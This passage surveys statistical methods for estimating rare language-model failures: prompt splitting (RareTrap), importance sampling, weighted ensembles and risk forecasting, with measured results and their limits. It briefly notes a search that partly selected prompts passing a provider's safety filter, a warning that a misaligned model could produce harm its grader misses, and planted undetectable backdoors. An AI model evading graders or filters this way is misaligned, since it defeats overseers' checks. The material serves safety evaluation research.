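Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to complete models, including two they could access only through an online service. Their method, RareTrap, needs a space in which small random changes make sense, so it draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses a small language model's representation of its vocabulary to convert them into a 40-token prompt. The failures are responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that are almost entirely repetition. Both waste computation and are easy to score.

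They ran it on ten open models and two frontier models. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, they reported that share directly. Otherwise they used splitting, which took at most 3,700 evaluations in the main tests. The table gives some of the estimated probabilities of a 20,000-token response.

| Model | Prompts built with Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts built with the model's own vocabulary |
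|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.034% | not tested |

These estimates do not measure the rates users would experience. The prompts are artificial strings, and changing how RareTrap builds them changed the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B by a factor of nearly 60. For Qwen3-14B, using 400 underlying numbers instead of 100 raised one estimate sevenfold. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models on the same distribution, but the table's two columns rank the models differently.

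Splitting clearly saved computation for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 3,700 evaluations, direct sampling would yield 1.2 hits on average, with a typical error of about 90%, compared with about 17% for splitting in the ideal case. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the original prompts with a safety filter but only about 30% at the last level, so the search was partly selecting for prompts that pass the filter.

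In four tests where direct sampling was also practical, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check this way.

Ties in the score can cause errors in RareTrap's estimate. RareTrap normally multiplies the estimate by 0.1 at each level, but if the threshold does not rise from the previous level, every sample already meets it and the correct factor is 1. Each such level could make the estimate ten times too low. In one test on Qwen3-14B, the threshold was 275 tokens at both the first and second levels. Eshra and colleagues list no probability for that test and acknowledge that their program does not correct for ties.

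### Sampling from a less safe model

RareTrap varies the prompt. Other methods fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random responses to it are harmful. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws responses from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often. If P(x) is the original model's probability of a response x, Q(x) is the proposal's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

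(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples and the proposal does so 20% of the time. If the proposal makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor, each one it produces gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 100 harmful responses give an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, with a typical error of 9%. Drawing 500 samples directly from the original model would produce an average of 0.05 harmful responses.

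Real weights vary much more, because P(x) and Q(x) are products over all the tokens in a response. If the proposal's probability differs from the original model's by 5% in the same direction at each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the proposal close to the original. They create it by altering the original model's internal activations. They then blend its predictions with the original's, and can switch back to the original partway through a response.

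The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This check covers failures with probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000. Some estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and direct sampling can't confirm those. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate when the proposal covers only some of the ways a model can fail. Suppose a failure has two forms, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the proposal produces the first in half of its responses and the second in one of every 100 million. In 1,000 samples, about 500 are of the first form and almost certainly none is of the second. The estimate is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, and the hits all have similar weights, so the error doesn't show in the samples. If the second form did appear once,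 its weight of 50 would raise the estimate to about 0.05, which is 50,000 times too high. These rare overestimates keep the average over all possible runs correct, even though almost every run gives about half the true value.

To address this problem, Yang and colleagues build their proposal by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for concentrating on a few ways of doing so. They tested the method on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they could check. When the event was the appearance of specified tokens in the output, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation for training.

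The estimates were still rough. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the smaller model needed only 128 samples per estimate after training, and 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16. That is enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to detect whether a repair halved the rate. The penalty also can't recover a form of the failure that the training signal doesn't capture.

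### Weighted ensembles

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a second model. The method starts many responses from the same prompt, pauses them at intervals, and sorts the unfinished responses into groups. It then gives promising groups more continuations and common, harmless-looking groups fewer, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

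For example, suppose 1,000 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. Giving 500 places to the promising group and 500 to the rest leaves each promising response with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If five of those 500 end in failure and no other response does, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001. Without regrouping, the ten promising responses would have had about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure at the same failure rate.

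Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the user forms the groups, but a bad choice of groups makes individual runs very unreliable. They tested the method on a 33-million-parameter model that wrote toxic continuations of a children's story about once in 80,000 responses. They ran the test 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Efficiency compared with direct sampling |
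|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Groups by severity score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Groups by internal activations, then by score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

The true value, from more than a million direct samples, was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs, compared with an expected 84% for direct sampling. Grouping by the severity score was also worse than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that the score measures how toxic the text already is, which does little to predict where a response is heading after the first few words. The score therefore became informative too late to guide the search. The model's internal activations contain earlier signs of what it will write.

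Even the best version is only about twice as efficient as direct sampling on this prompt, and the estimate from a single run is typically off by more than the true value. The method of Angell and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues also tested, had a spread of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵, wider than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from direct sampling with the same number of samples. With such wide spreads, 40 runs are too few to rank the methods by how close their averages came to the true value.

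In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference values than those from the method of Angell and colleagues. Some of the failures tested were common enough to estimate by direct sampling. For example, one disinformation request had a harmful response rate of 2.6%. Directly sampling the same number of responses, 1,024, would yield 27 harmful ones on average and a typical relative error of 19%.

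The weighted ensembles that used internal activations have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the severity threshold for another story from 5 to 3, which made the event about six times as common, and reused the old samples. These ensembles had errors of 1 to 2%. The two methods with proposals had errors of about 60%, because their samples were concentrated on the original failures. Evaluators often revise what they count as harmful, so reusing samples could save them from repeating expensive tests.

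### Forecasting from small samples

Evaluators usually test thousands of prompts, but users may send billions. If a fraction F of prompts have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. When F is 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 prompts and 99.3% for 5,000.

The formula can't predict prompts riskier than any in the test, because F is then 1 and the forecast is zero. Jones and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observed values to larger ones. As a simplified example, suppose 100 of 1,000 tested prompts have a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, ten above 10⁻⁵ and one above 10⁻⁴. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in failure probability. If that pattern continues, a million prompts should include about one with a failure probability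 above 10%.

Such a forecast needs the failure probability of every tested prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that estimating these probabilities by sampling would take too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful output instead. That probability excludes other ways of giving the same harmful answer. Importance sampling can estimate the failure probabilities more directly.

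Angell and colleagues tested their forecasts by estimating risks for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicting the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than forecasting for a real deployment. They divided the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. Such a forecast can't anticipate a new type of prompt that behaves differently from those in the sample. If one prompt in ten million triggers a separate failure, a test of a few thousand prompts will probably contain no sign of it.

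### Flat scores, unreliable graders and hidden triggers

Multilevel splitting works only if the score rises before the failure occurs. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains an exact sequence of eight tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a random eight-token string has a 10⁻⁴⁰ probability of matching that sequence. If a prompt with seven of the eight tokens scores no higher than one with none, no intermediate threshold can pick out the closer prompts, and the search is no better than random guessing.

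Many failures of AI agents are yes-or-no events, such as deleting important data. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score for an unfinished run would be the probability that it ends in failure, but computing it already requires solving the estimation problem. They suggest instead guiding the search by whether the agent takes a step necessary for the failure, such as issuing a delete command, and checking the full definition of failure separately. This step can also occur in many harmless runs, but it must occur on every important route to the failure, because the proposal may neglect any route without it.

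The grader also introduces error, which more samples don't remove. If a failure occurs once in a million responses and the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, only about 1% of the flagged responses are real failures. A search can make this worse because it favours responses the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Experts can correct for false alarms by reading a random sample of the flagged responses, weighted in the same way as the estimate. If nine in 100 are real failures, the evaluator can multiply the estimate by 0.09.

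Missed failures are harder to correct, because the evaluator doesn't know which harmless-looking responses to read. A grader that catches only half of the failures raises the bound after n clean trials from 3/n to 6/n, and one that always misses a certain kind of failure gives no bound on that kind. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that its grader doesn't recognise.

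Someone who tampers with a model can also hide a failure on purpose. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can tell some image classifiers with planted triggers apart from clean ones.
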